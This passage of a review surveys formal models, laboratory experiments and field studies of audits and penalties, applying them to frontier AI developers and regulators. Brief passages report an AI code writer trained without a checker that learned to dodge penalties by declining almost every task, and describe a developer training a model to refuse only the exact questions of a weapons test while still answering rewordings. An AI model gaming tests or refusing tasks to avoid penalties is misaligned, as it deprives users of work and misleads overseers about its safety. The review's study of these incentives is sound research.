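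Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) gets much closer to full compliance by adding a third group, whose members face an audit every time and can never leave. Taxpayers caught cheating in the first group, which is small and audited fairly often, move to the second, which is large and rarely audited. Anyone audited in the second group moves to the third if caught cheating and returns to the first if found honest. The threat of permanent audits keeps people in the second group honest, and they stay there for a long time because audits are rare. Greenberg shows that an enforcement agency can make evasion as rare as it likes within a given budget, provided that taxpayers discount the future little enough.

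That condition is demanding. Suppose a developer gains 20 by skipping its work in a quarter, audits catch every violation, and the penalty is only 25. Random audits would have to cover 80 percent of quarters to deter it. Greenberg's scheme could get compliance in 91 percent of quarters with an average audit rate of 9 percent, using rates of 50 percent in the small group and 5 percent in the large one. But the developer would have to discount the future by less than about 0.75 percent a year, because it risks losing only occasional chances to cheat in the distant future. A company that would pay heavily to release a model a few months sooner is far less patient than that.

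Mistaken findings are another weakness. Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes fault compliant firms, every firm eventually enters the third group and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period. With a 5 percent audit rate and one false alarm in ten audits, this would take a developer in the large group about 50 years on average, but more frequent audits would shorten that time. The regulator could let developers earn their way out of the third group, though this would weaken the threat that keeps them compliant.

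## Formal models of AI developers and their regulators

The games so far could apply to any industry in which a regulator checks work it cannot see. Since 2023, researchers have also modelled features that matter especially for AI, such as races between companies, tests that give only statistical evidence, and business customers who depend on one supplier. Five of these models reach different conclusions about audits and penalties, largely because they differ in what each party can observe and in whether the regulator responds to companies' actions.

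### Paying private regulators in a race

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study regulatory markets, in which a government sets safety targets and requires each AI company to hire a private regulator to check whether it meets them. In the model, the government only decides how to pay the regulators and is not a player. A private regulator first chooses whether to invest in good evaluation tools and staff. If it doesn't, it has no chance of detecting unsafe work. The companies see whether the regulator has invested and then decide whether to work safely.

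Two companies race for a prize worth 100 per period. If both work safely, each has an even chance of winning and expects 49 after safety costs of 1. A company that cuts corners against a safe rival works 1.5 times as fast and wins, so the prize is worth 150 per period to it, but it has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out the gain. It therefore expects 60, more than the 49 it would expect from working safely. A regulator with good tools catches the company 60 percent of the time and slows it to half the safe speed. When caught, the company has a one-in-three chance of winning. Its overall expected payoff from cutting corners falls to 44, so it prefers to work safely.

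The investment leaves the regulator with a loss of 1, which the government can cover in two ways. A bounty pays the regulator for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant incentive" (Bova and colleagues' term) pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through. With either payment set at 1.2, the regulator compares the following outcomes.

| | Regulator invests, so companies work safely | Regulator does not invest, so companies cut corners |
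|---|---|---|
| **Bounty** | −1 | 0 |
| **Vigilant incentive** | 0.2 | 0 |

A regulator whose income comes from bounties loses that income when it invests, because the companies see the investment and commit no violations, and a larger bounty doesn't change this. The vigilant incentive works as long as the payment exceeds 1, because it rewards the regulator for deterring violations.

Bova and colleagues then let 50 companies and 50 regulators copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something else. Under bounties, almost all regulators stop investing and the companies cut corners. Under vigilant incentives, investment and safe work are much more common, but the market sometimes reverts to low investment and corner-cutting. While regulators invest, a company that always works safely earns the same as one that would cut corners if it could, so chance can eliminate the second kind.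 Once every company always works safely, a regulator without tools keeps the full 1.2 and one with tools keeps 0.2 after costs, so regulators stop investing and companies start cutting corners again.

Bounties fail because companies can see how hard the regulator is looking. If they couldn't, a large bounty could support some enforcement, as in the one-round game. With a bounty of 10, a regulator would find it worthwhile to invest once one company in six was cutting corners.

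Vigilant incentives require the government to discover what private regulators missed, which is difficult. At a payment of 1.2, it must discover more than 83 percent of those failures, or a regulator does better by not investing and hoping nobody notices. At a payment of 3, discovering a third of them is enough. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs strong monitoring of its own. Private regulators therefore don't remove the problem of hidden effort, because the government still has to detect whether the regulators are making an effort.

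The model also includes the loss from slowing companies down when the risk is low and society would gain from speed. A government agency that always looks hard deters more unsafe work than a regulatory market, but it causes more of this loss. Private regulators stop looking hard when they can't deter companies, because the vigilant incentive then pays too little. Bova and colleagues treat this as an advantage, though they find that overregulation matters much less when a disaster would do great harm to outsiders.

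### An auditor that keeps the fines

People in the EU and China can ask a company to delete their personal data, but a model trained on the data retains traces of it. Machine unlearning adjusts the model to remove those traces without retraining it from scratch. This tends to make the model less accurate, so its operator has a reason not to do it thoroughly. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models how thoroughly the operator chooses to unlearn and how an auditor tries to check.

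The operator chooses a number *ε*, which limits how far the model may differ statistically from one that never saw the deleted data. Apart from a tiny failure probability, no result may be more than *e*^*ε* times as likely under one model as under the other. Complete removal means *ε* = 0, and larger values mean weaker unlearning. At the same time, the auditor chooses how many tests to run, *m*. Neither sees the other's choice. The tests detect incomplete removal with probability

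1 − *e*^(−*mε*),

and if even one test fails, the operator pays a fine *F* and has to repeat the unlearning to a required standard.

The auditor cares about deletion, the fines it collects and the cost of its tests. But the operator chooses *ε* without seeing *m*, so extra tests cannot influence that choice. The auditor therefore maximizes fines minus testing costs. If each test costs *c*, it runs ln(*Fε*/*c*)/*ε* tests, or none when *ε* is below *c*/*F*.

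Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Their formula gives the following values when users delete 5 percent of the data and a test costs 1.

| Fine | Remaining trace, *ε* | Tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.10 | 14.0 | 74% |

As fines rise, each further increase improves deletion less, because the last traces are the most expensive to remove. Lin and colleagues call this penalty saturation and warn that very high fines impose social costs without proportional gains. Each doubling of the fine still removes about a third of the remaining trace.

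The number of tests rises with the fine, rather than falling as in the penalty paradox, mainly because this auditor keeps the fine. If its reward for a catch stayed at 20 while the fine doubled to 40, it would run 7.3 tests and *ε* would fall only to 0.12. About half of the fine's effect in the table therefore comes from the auditor's financial interest.

The paper's most surprising result is that, when the fine is high, the auditor eventually tests less as deletion requests increase. With a fine of 30, it runs 4.6 tests when users delete 1 percent of the data, 11.0 when they delete 3.5 percent and 9.8 when they delete 25 percent. Thorough unlearning does more damage to the model when there is more data to remove, so the operator does it less thoroughly. This makes the operator's shortfall easier to detect, and the chance of detection rises from 17 to 63 to 79 percent across the three cases,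 even though the auditor runs slightly fewer tests in the third than in the second.

Lin and colleagues point out that China, which has steep fines and probably many requests, has reduced its data protection audits, while several EU countries have increased theirs. This is weak support, because China and those countries differ in many other ways and the audits cover much more than unlearning.

A similar effect could occur in frontier AI if a law required many more tests and developers responded by doing each one badly. But the auditor could save effort only if bad work were easier to detect, and carelessly run tests may not be.

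In a second version of the game, the auditor announces the number of tests before the operator acts. This always raises the auditor's total payoff, but it can weaken deletion. With a fine of 20, the 5 percent deletion rate and equal weights on revenue and deletion, the auditor announces 4.6 tests instead of running 7.4 in secret, and *ε* rises from 0.14 to 0.17. Leshem and Tabbach's enforcer normally used commitment to enforce more, because it wanted less harm. An auditor that profits from fines can commit to fewer tests so that violations remain profitable to catch.

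Lin and colleagues report that disclosure raises the auditor's payoff by up to 563 percent and the operator's by up to 41 percent. Neither figure measures how well the operator deletes people's data, so the result doesn't show that announced audits protect people better. It does suggest that regulators who publish their audit plans should not keep the fines.

### Good documentation and too little prevention

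A developer can make its system easy to audit without making it safe. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a vendor selling an AI system to a business customer chooses separately how auditable to make the system and how much harm to prevent. The customer sees both choices, then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. The regulator can penalize the vendor for harm only if someone has usable evidence. The regulator's penalties and audits are fixed in advance, not chosen within the model.

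Customers buy only systems that meet a minimum standard of auditability. The vendor meets that standard exactly, because more auditability would cost money and create evidence against the vendor. It then prevents harm only until doing more would cost more than the penalties avoided. Heyes (1994) had already analysed how firms can make it easier or harder for environmental inspectors to build a case.

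The customer's monitoring could supply the missing evidence. But a customer that has built its operations around the system can't credibly threaten to leave, so it gains less from proving a fault and monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty, so it prevents less harm. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the visible standard but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

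In the worked example, harm has a 60 percent chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing, and the best level of prevention eliminates that risk.

| | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's prevention | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching vendors is very costly | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier and there are strong independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

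The audits alone account for the result in the last row. By Burnat and Davidson's formula, audits less than half as strong as those in the example would eliminate harm at any switching cost. Burnat and Davidson also show that mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm encourage prevention, because neither depends on evidence that the vendor controls.

The model assumes that these audits cost the regulator nothing and continue at full strength even when no harm is left to find, so the regulator is never tempted to stop auditing once everyone complies. This assumption also removes the penalty paradox. In the first row, doubling the penalty raises prevention from 0.23 to 0.41 because the regulator never responds by auditing less. The model therefore shows what credible independent audits could achieve, but not whether a regulator would keep paying for them.

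The vendor's safety effort is only partly hidden in this model, because the customer sees it perfectly but a failure is hard to prove to the regulator. In practice, few companies that buy access to a frontier model know how carefully the developer tested it. If the customer in the model had to guess, prevention would fall from 0.33 to 0.27 when switching is easier and from 0.23 to 0.21 when it is very costly. It would fall because a vendor whose effort is visible has an extra reason to do more, since a reassured customer monitors less and so collects less evidence against it, and hiding the effort removes that reason.

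Because the vendor pays only after harm occurs, the model suits frequent harms, such as faulty credit decisions, better than rare catastrophes. For a catastrophe, penalties for skipped safety work would have to apply before any harm occurred.

### Violations that return in a new form

A developer penalized for cutting a biological weapons test short might run the next test for its full length but with careless instructions. The result would be just as unreliable, and the regulator would have to discover the new flaw. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study this kind of response in a general model of a regulator and a firm. The regulator first commits to a detection technology. The firm then chooses whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the new version stays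 hidden until the regulator detects it.

Jin and colleagues find three Markov perfect equilibria, in which each choice depends only on the current situation. In the first, full compliance, the firm never starts the harmful conduct. In the second, harm until recognition, the firm continues the conduct until the regulator catches it and then stops. In the third, persistent redesign, the firm replaces each violation with a new one.

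In a simplified example with invented figures, a violation earns a firm $2 million a month, the sanction is $10 million and a redesign costs $6 million. The firm is assumed to value later earnings as much as immediate ones. Violating is worthwhile if a version earns more than $10 million before the regulator finds it, and redesigning is worthwhile if the new version earns more than $16 million before it is found.

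| Chance of detection each month | Average earnings per version | What the firm does | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million | Keeps redesigning | 0.6 a year |
| 12% | $16.7 million | Keeps redesigning | 1.4 a year |
| 15% | $13.3 million | Stops once caught | One in total |
| 25% | $8 million | Never starts | None |

Persistent redesign ends once the detection rate passes a threshold of 12.5 percent. A regulator that raises detection from 5 to 12 percent more than doubles its caseload without reducing the harm, because the firm replaces every version it loses. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. A small further investment takes the regulator past the threshold, and the firm stops after its first sanction.

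The firm may also use AI. If AI tools cut the redesign cost in the example to $2 million, the threshold rises to 16.7 percent, and a detection rate of 15 percent is no longer enough to deter violations. A regulator that invested just enough last year could find the firm violating the rules again.

Congestion is worse when people have to review what an AI monitor flags. Suppose a monitor flags 200 cases a month, of which 20 are real violations, and staff can review 50. They will confirm about 5 violations. If the monitor flagged twice as many real violations and twice as many false alarms, they would still confirm about 5. If only the false alarms were halved from the original number, they would confirm about 9. Jin and colleagues conclude that when reviewers are scarce, the accuracy of the flags matters as much as how many violations the monitor detects.

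The arms race continues only if sanctions stay bounded and each new version is hard to find. If the second sanction in the example were $20 million, the threshold would fall to 7.7 percent. It would also fall if the regulator learned from each case and recognised the next version sooner. The law article *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* makes a similar argument, stresses how quickly the regulator recognises new versions, and extends the idea to phishing and robocalls.

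The model gives regulators of frontier AI a reason not to enforce safety duties by prohibiting shortcuts one at a time. A broader duty to test competently would also cover shortcuts redesigned to avoid a specific prohibition, but a breach would be harder to prove.

### Weak rules for the companies downstream

Many developers sell access to specialist companies that adapt a general model for a particular use, such as medical advice. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask whether a safety rule should apply to the developer, the specialist or both. In their game, the regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue, the developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and each company's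 costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

Their basic example sets the revenue per unit of safety and both cost parameters to 1. If the companies split the revenue equally, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
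| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule in the second row slightly lowers final safety. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 in any case, so it does nothing and leaves all the work to the specialist. With the same revenue split, a floor just above 0.375 would reduce final safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue, some floor reduces final safety.

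The rule in the last row doubles safety and makes both companies better off. Each would like the other to do more, but without a rule neither can trust the other to keep an agreement to do so. Regulation binds both companies, which might explain why some ask for it.

Both results assume that the companies obey the rule, and the model has no audits. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer wrote that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use audits, liability or taxes.

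Hidden effort would change both results. Suppose the specialist could ignore the 0.49 floor undetected. If the developer did nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25, and the developer's profit would be only 0.125. The developer would do better to resume its own work, which would return final safety to 0.50. In this example, the weak rule backfires only if the specialist's expected penalty for ignoring it is at least 0.058. Better enforcement of a badly placed rule can therefore make the product less safe.

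The stronger pair of rules works only if it is enforced. If the specialist kept to its floor of 1, the developer could gain 0.164 by secretly stopping at 0.29 instead of its floor of 0.50. If the developer kept to its floor, the specialist could gain 0.063 by stopping at 0.75. The developer's gain from cheating is more than twice as large, so with equal detection rates, deterring the developer would take a heavier penalty.

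Laufer and colleagues also assume that buyers can recognise safety and will pay for it. If buyers could not see safety at all, neither company would invest in it without a rule, and no floor could make matters worse. The result that a floor can backfire therefore applies most to visible qualities, such as how often a medical chatbot gives bad advice, and least to the hidden work of looking for catastrophic risks.

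### What the models have in common

| Model | Is safety effort hidden? | Can the regulator commit? | Is the equilibrium unique? | Does it examine stability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bova and colleagues | Yes, unless a regulator invests in detection | Yes, companies see its investment before they act | Not at every level of risk | Yes, with companies and regulators that imitate each other |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Only when it announces its tests | Yes | No |
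| Burnat and Davidson | From the regulator, but not from the customer | Yes, by assumption | Yes | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Until the regulator detects the violation | Yes | There are three kinds | It shows how investment shifts the equilibrium |
| Laufer and colleagues | No | Yes, by assumption | Yes, apart from ties | No |

None of these models is calibrated to frontier safety work. Lin and colleagues come closest to using real measurements. They measured how unlearning affects accuracy, but in a 7,850-parameter classifier of handwritten digits trained on 1,000 examples, and they chose the fines and audit costs themselves. Burnat and Davidson describe their own numbers as illustrative. The models are useful for showing how an incentive might work, but a legislature cannot use them to decide how large a fine should be or how many audits to fund.

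These models also do not resolve the dispute over the penalty paradox. None includes the regulator Tsebelis had in mind, which pays for each audit, gains nothing from a larger fine and can't commit to an audit rate.

Only Bova and colleagues ask what happens after a disturbance, and their answer relies on imitation among 50 companies. Lin and colleagues' formulas allow a further check, because both of their players respond directly to each other. Suppose that the operator and the auditor take turns to choose their best responses. If *x* is the number of tests multiplied by *ε*, each exchange multiplies a small disturbance by

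|1 − *x*| / (*x*(2 + *x*)).

Behaviour returns to the equilibrium if this factor is below 1, which happens when the equilibrium chance of detection exceeds about 26 percent. With a fine of 30, users who delete 2 percent of the data give a detection chance of 43 percent, and each exchange shrinks the disturbance to less than a third of its size. If they delete 1 percent, the chance is 17 percent and each exchange doubles the disturbance. Audits are barely worthwhile for the auditor when detection is that unlikely, so a slight change in the operator's behaviour makes the auditor test much more or much less.

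This is a concern for frontier AI, where audits may miss most careless work. At a detection chance of 10 percent, each exchange would multiply the disturbance by four. Behaviour would then settle only if the auditor moved less than about 40 percent of the way to its best response each time.

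## Experiments with people and simulated firms

The predictions of the games so far depend on how strongly each side reacts to the other. In the penalty paradox, for example, inspectors must reduce their inspections just enough to cancel the effect of a higher fine. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do this, because the experimenter sets every payoff and sees every violation, including those that no inspector catches.

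### A theft game in Leipzig

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing the paradox. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes two experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors, each matched with one inspectee per period. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 for catching a thief. In the first experiment, the penalty was 6 points for 15 periods and then 25 points for another 15. The second experiment reversed the order.

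With these payoffs, the one-round game predicts a theft rate of 50 percent under both penalties. The table compares the predictions with the middle half of the period averages.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low penalty, first experiment** | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| **Low penalty, second experiment** | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
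| **High penalty, first experiment** | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| **High penalty, second experiment** | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Raising the penalty for theft makes inspectors inspect less, as the paradox predicts, but it also reduces theft. In theory, the higher penalty in this design should cut inspections by 63 percentage points and leave theft unchanged. *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut 2006) estimated that it cut inspections by only about 15 points and theft by about 21.

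These two departures from the theory are consistent with each other. Under the high penalty, inspectors still checked so often that a theft worth 5 points carried an expected penalty of about 8 to 14 points, so anyone who cared only about money should have stopped stealing. Under the low penalty, the expected penalty was below 4 points, so the same person should have stolen every time. Inspectees stole less often under the high penalty than under the low one, but they didn't stop entirely under the high penalty or steal every time under the low one.

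The inspectors had little reason to choose carefully. According to Rauhut's presentation, a point was worth 10 cents to an inspectee but only 2 cents to an inspector. An inspector who checked when 40 percent of inspectees were stealing lost 1 point on average, or 2 cents. A regulator deciding whether to keep paying an audit team has far more to lose, so it might relax more than these inspectors did, unless its budget or contracts prevent it.

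Rauhut and Junker explained the results with simulated players who learn from experience how often others steal or inspect. When these players always choose the better option, their average rates match the equilibrium, but the rates swing widely around it. A little randomness in their choices quickly removes the swings, and higher penalties then deter theft. The simulation fits the human data best when chance has about half the weight in each decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfectly rational, contrary to the usual argument that it deters because criminals calculate.

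In the best-fitting simulation, randomness pulls every rate towards 50 percent, which happened to be the equilibrium theft rate in Leipzig. If the equilibrium violation rate were 10 percent, the same randomness would tend to raise violations. A company with a legal department probably decides less randomly than a student does, so it may follow the paradox more closely.

These experiments kept the inspector's reward constant, so they did not test Tsebelis's advice to reward inspectors for catching offenders. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) examined that advice. In theory, a larger reward should reduce crime and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Rauhut and Junker's noisy simulations suggest instead that inspectors would inspect more when their reward is larger.

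### Fines and bonuses between the same two people

The Leipzig groups changed every period, whereas a regulator deals with the same few developers for years. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, kept 89 pairs together for at least 70 rounds at the University of Nottingham. One person in each pair was an employee who could work or shirk, and the other was an employer who could inspect. Working earned the employee 20 points. Shirking earned 35 without an inspection and 15 with one. The employer earned the following:

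| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer inspects** | 30 | 10 |
| **Employer does not inspect** | 45 | 5 |

In the single-round equilibrium, the employee shirks with a probability of 75 percent, and the employer inspects with the same probability. Some employers could also fine or reward the employee after seeing the result. Each point they spent took 3 points from the employee or gave them 3, up to a maximum of 15. A selfish employer would never spend these points in a single round, so the predicted probabilities stay the same.

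| | Shirking, predicted | Shirking, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No fines or bonuses** | 75% | 46% | 75% | 70% |
| **Fines, only after an inspection** | 75% | 29% | 75% | 56% |
| **Fines at any time** | 75% | 29% | 75% | 55% |
| **Bonuses, only after an inspection** | 75% | 29% | 75% | 76% |
| **Bonuses at any time** | 75% | 15% | 75% | 32% |

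Without fines or bonuses, employers inspected about as often as the theory predicts, but employees shirked much less than predicted. They gave up little by working, because at that inspection rate shirking earned only about 21 points on average.

Adding fines lowered both shirking and inspections, as in Leipzig, although the fall in inspections was not statistically significant. When employers could fine only after an inspection, they spent an average of 2.1 points on each shirker they caught, which cost the employee 6.3. An employee who expected this would be indifferent between working and shirking at an inspection rate of 57 percent, almost exactly the rate that employers chose. The theory predicted shirking badly, however. Because fining also costs the employer points, the same calculation predicts that shirking should have risen to about 84 percent, but it fell.

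The fines seem to have worked mainly as a threat. Employees who were caught shirking and given the maximum fine shirked again in the next round 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent after no fine. Bonuses worked when employers paid them. After the largest bonus without an inspection, employees shirked in only 2 percent of the following rounds, compared with 32 percent when an employer withheld the bonus. Some of this gap may reflect pairs that were already cooperating. Only employers benefited from fines, while both sides benefited from bonuses. Employers who could use both relied mainly on bonuses.

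The best result in the table does not apply to hidden safety effort, because employers could tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, and so could reward work without inspecting. A regulator usually has to audit to find out. The treatment that required an inspection before a bonus is a closer comparison. In that treatment, shirking fell no further than it did with fines, and inspections stayed at 76 percent.

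Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme, in which people with bad records face more inspections and higher fines. Violations rose when compliance became more expensive and when release from the strict group became less likely, as the model predicts. But violations rose gradually, whereas in the model everyone switches at a threshold. This weakens schemes set just inside a threshold, such as the earlier example with a 25 percent chance of release. Real people in that example's strict group would probably comply only some of the time.

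These experiments provide good evidence about the direction in which people respond, because the payoffs were known and the treatments differed in only a few respects. They are weak evidence about how strongly a company would respond. The Nottingham participants earned about £13 each, decided alone and finished in 40 minutes, whereas a developer's decision to skip a test may involve hundreds of millions of dollars and several managers who disagree.

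### Language models as regulators and developers

Simulations with language models are cheaper than experiments with people and can include more players. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a model play a user who decides whether to adopt an AI product, a developer who decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator who decides whether to enforce them. Compliance lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, a penalty lowers it by 1.5, and adoption raises the developer's and the regulator's payoffs by 4 each. Enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5.

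In one version, users trust the product only if the regulator has a reputation for strictness. When enforcement is cheap, a strict regulator then earns 3.5 from a compliant developer's product, and the developer earns 3.5 by complying and 2.5 by violating. Trust, compliance and enforcement support one another. But distrust can also sustain itself, because if users reject the product regardless of the regulator's reputation, neither compliance nor enforcement is worth its cost.

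The two language models tested, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, behaved in opposite ways. In single rounds, GPT-4o agents tended towards trust and compliance, even when enforcement cost the regulator more than adoption was worth to it. Mistral agents tended towards distrust, violations and lax enforcement, even when enforcement cost little. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while Mistral agents became less cooperative at first and then recovered. When Buscemi and colleagues gave agents personalities, such as a cautious user or a lenient regulator, most combinations ended in distrust with both models.

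The result reversed when the researchers changed the model, so it is better evidence about the models than about regulation. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the agents combine the stated payoffs with attitudes from their training data, such as public distrust of regulators. The study varied the reward for catching violations but not the penalty for committing them, so it did not test the penalty paradox. GPT-4o regulators did enforce more when more developers were violating, as Tsebelis's argument requires. Both models are now old, and newer ones might calculate their payoffs more accurately, but they would not necessarily be better at predicting what a company would do.

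*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) simulates a narrower problem with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposes a deal and may attach claims that the risk manager can check, for example that the risk is within a set limit. When the trader attached no claims, the risk manager rejected most borderline deals, including acceptable ones. Approvals recovered when claims were attached, and few bad deals got through whether audits were frequent or rare. But the researchers wrote the rule that rejects unsupported borderline proposals, and that rule may explain the low rate of bad approvals better than the audits do. For an AI regulator, this suggests requiring specific, checkable statements in safety reports, since an auditor can do little with a general assurance.

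Training models against each other is closer to the adjustment processes in the theory than prompting them is. Agarwal and colleagues point out that training generally does not settle into the mixed equilibrium between their code writer and its checker, so they kept changing the rewards to hold the pair near a state in which the writer behaves well and the checker rarely has to step in. When they trained the writer without a checker, it learned to avoid penalties by declining almost every task.

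### Firms that know how the audit works

A different kind of simulation leaves out motives and examines which forms of cheating an audit policy would miss. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a score between 0 and 1 every six months for six years. An auditor compares some reports with the true value and flags gaps too large to be sampling error. If *p* is the reported score and *n* the number of cases behind it, the auditor flags a gap larger than

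1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 0.5, the limit is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. A firm that overstates its score by 0.05 therefore fails an audit of 1,000 cases but passes an audit of 100. The table shows how three tactics perform against three audit policies.

| Firm's tactic | Audit every third report | Same audits, but samples under 500 fail | Two audits, then every report after a suspicious gap |
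|---|---|---|---|
| **Overstates every report by 0.05, with 1,000 cases** | Caught at first audit | Caught at first audit | Caught at first audit |
| **Overstates only when no audit is due** | Never caught | Never caught | Never caught |
| **Overstates every report by 0.05, with 100 cases** | Never caught | Caught at first audit | Never caught |

Auditing more often does not help against the small sample. In the last column, the suspicious gap raises the number of audits from two to eight, but it passes each one because it could be sampling error. A minimum sample size does not help against a firm that cheats only between audits, and an honest firm with few cases to report would also fail it.

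Escalation does worst against a firm that knows the schedule. The firm reports honestly in the two scheduled audits, so it never triggers any more and can overstate its score in the remaining ten reports. With an audit every third report, it could do so in only eight. Policies based on past results therefore need some audits that the firm cannot predict. Burnat and Davidson tested four secret, randomly chosen audit dates against a firm that always overstated its score and one that guessed when the audits would come. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs.

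Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. An honest firm whose figures vary by chance fails about 5 percent of audits, so almost one in five such firms would fail at least one of four audits. A stricter test keeps that share to 6.5 percent or less, but takes about nine months longer, on average, to catch a firm that calculates its score in five ways and reports the best result.

Frontier developers could easily use the small-sample tactic. A test that needs expert staff or a lot of computing power may have only a few dozen trials, so it could give a reassuring result even when the risk is considerable. A regulator could counter this by setting a minimum number of trials for each required test.

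The benchmark does not measure how often firms would use these tactics. Its simulated firm gains nothing by cheating and loses nothing when caught, and Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the overstatement so that a small sample would hide it. The results apply to any firm that adopts the tactics, but whether a firm would adopt them depends, as in the audit game, on what it would gain by cheating and the penalty it would face if caught.

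### How much harm a good score can hide

Regulators of online platforms increasingly accept scores as evidence of compliance. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, ask how much harmful content a platform can still recommend while meeting a target score. Suppose software rates every post from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the platform passes if the average rating of what it recommends is at most 0.20. A hateful post might get 0.85 in its original wording and 0.10 after a small change. The platform could then recommend only hateful posts and still pass, as long as it uses the changed wording.

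Their remedy is to group all versions that mean the same thing and give each one the highest rating in its group. If *α* is the lowest such rating among the harmful groups, each harmful recommendation adds at least *α* to the total. The harmful share of recommendations, *H*, then cannot exceed the average rating, *M*, divided by *α*. Allowing for mistakes in the grouping or labels, the bound is

*H* ≤ *M*/*α* + *η*,

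where *η* is the largest share of recommendations that could involve such mistakes. With *M* = 0.20, *α* = 0.85 and no mistakes, at most 23.5 percent of recommendations are harmful, however the platform behaves. Without the grouping, the lowest harmful rating is 0.10 and the ceiling is 200 percent, which rules out nothing.

Burnat and Davidson tested this on 500 invented catalogues of posts, with a platform that chose whatever benefited it most within the 0.20 limit. All of its recommendations were harmful under the ordinary score, compared with an average of 11.6 percent under the repaired score, which also reduced the platform's benefit by about a quarter. When the score used the average rating in each group instead of the highest, 26.6 percent of recommendations were harmful. These tests illustrate the bound, but the catalogues suited it because every harmful group had at least one version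 that the software rated 0.75 or higher.

A real audit could easily fall short of that. If the software gave some harmful group a highest rating of only 0.05, the ceiling would be 400 percent. The labels must also be accurate for each version, not just on average. If the auditor labels even one harmful post as harmless, the platform can recommend it to everyone. Burnat and Davidson therefore warn that high agreement among the people who label posts is not enough to set *η*.

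The same weakness could affect tests of frontier models. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact questions in a biological weapons test, yet the model could still answer them when they are reworded. An auditor could counter this by asking each question in many ways and scoring the model on its most dangerous answer. But the bound covers only versions the auditor has listed, and a determined user can think of others. The bound also limits the share of output that is harmful. That is a sensible target for a social media feed, but it gives little protection where a single answer could do catastrophic harm.

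## Field studies of audits in other industries

Unlike a laboratory experimenter, who sees every violation, a regulator has records of only the violations that somebody found and reported. A fall in recorded violations may therefore mean better conduct or worse audits. To tell which, the most useful field studies measure the same thing both through the official system and independently. The gap between the two measurements shows how much the official audits miss.

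### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own audit firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test different rules (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly assigned about half of them to the new rules for two years.

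Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

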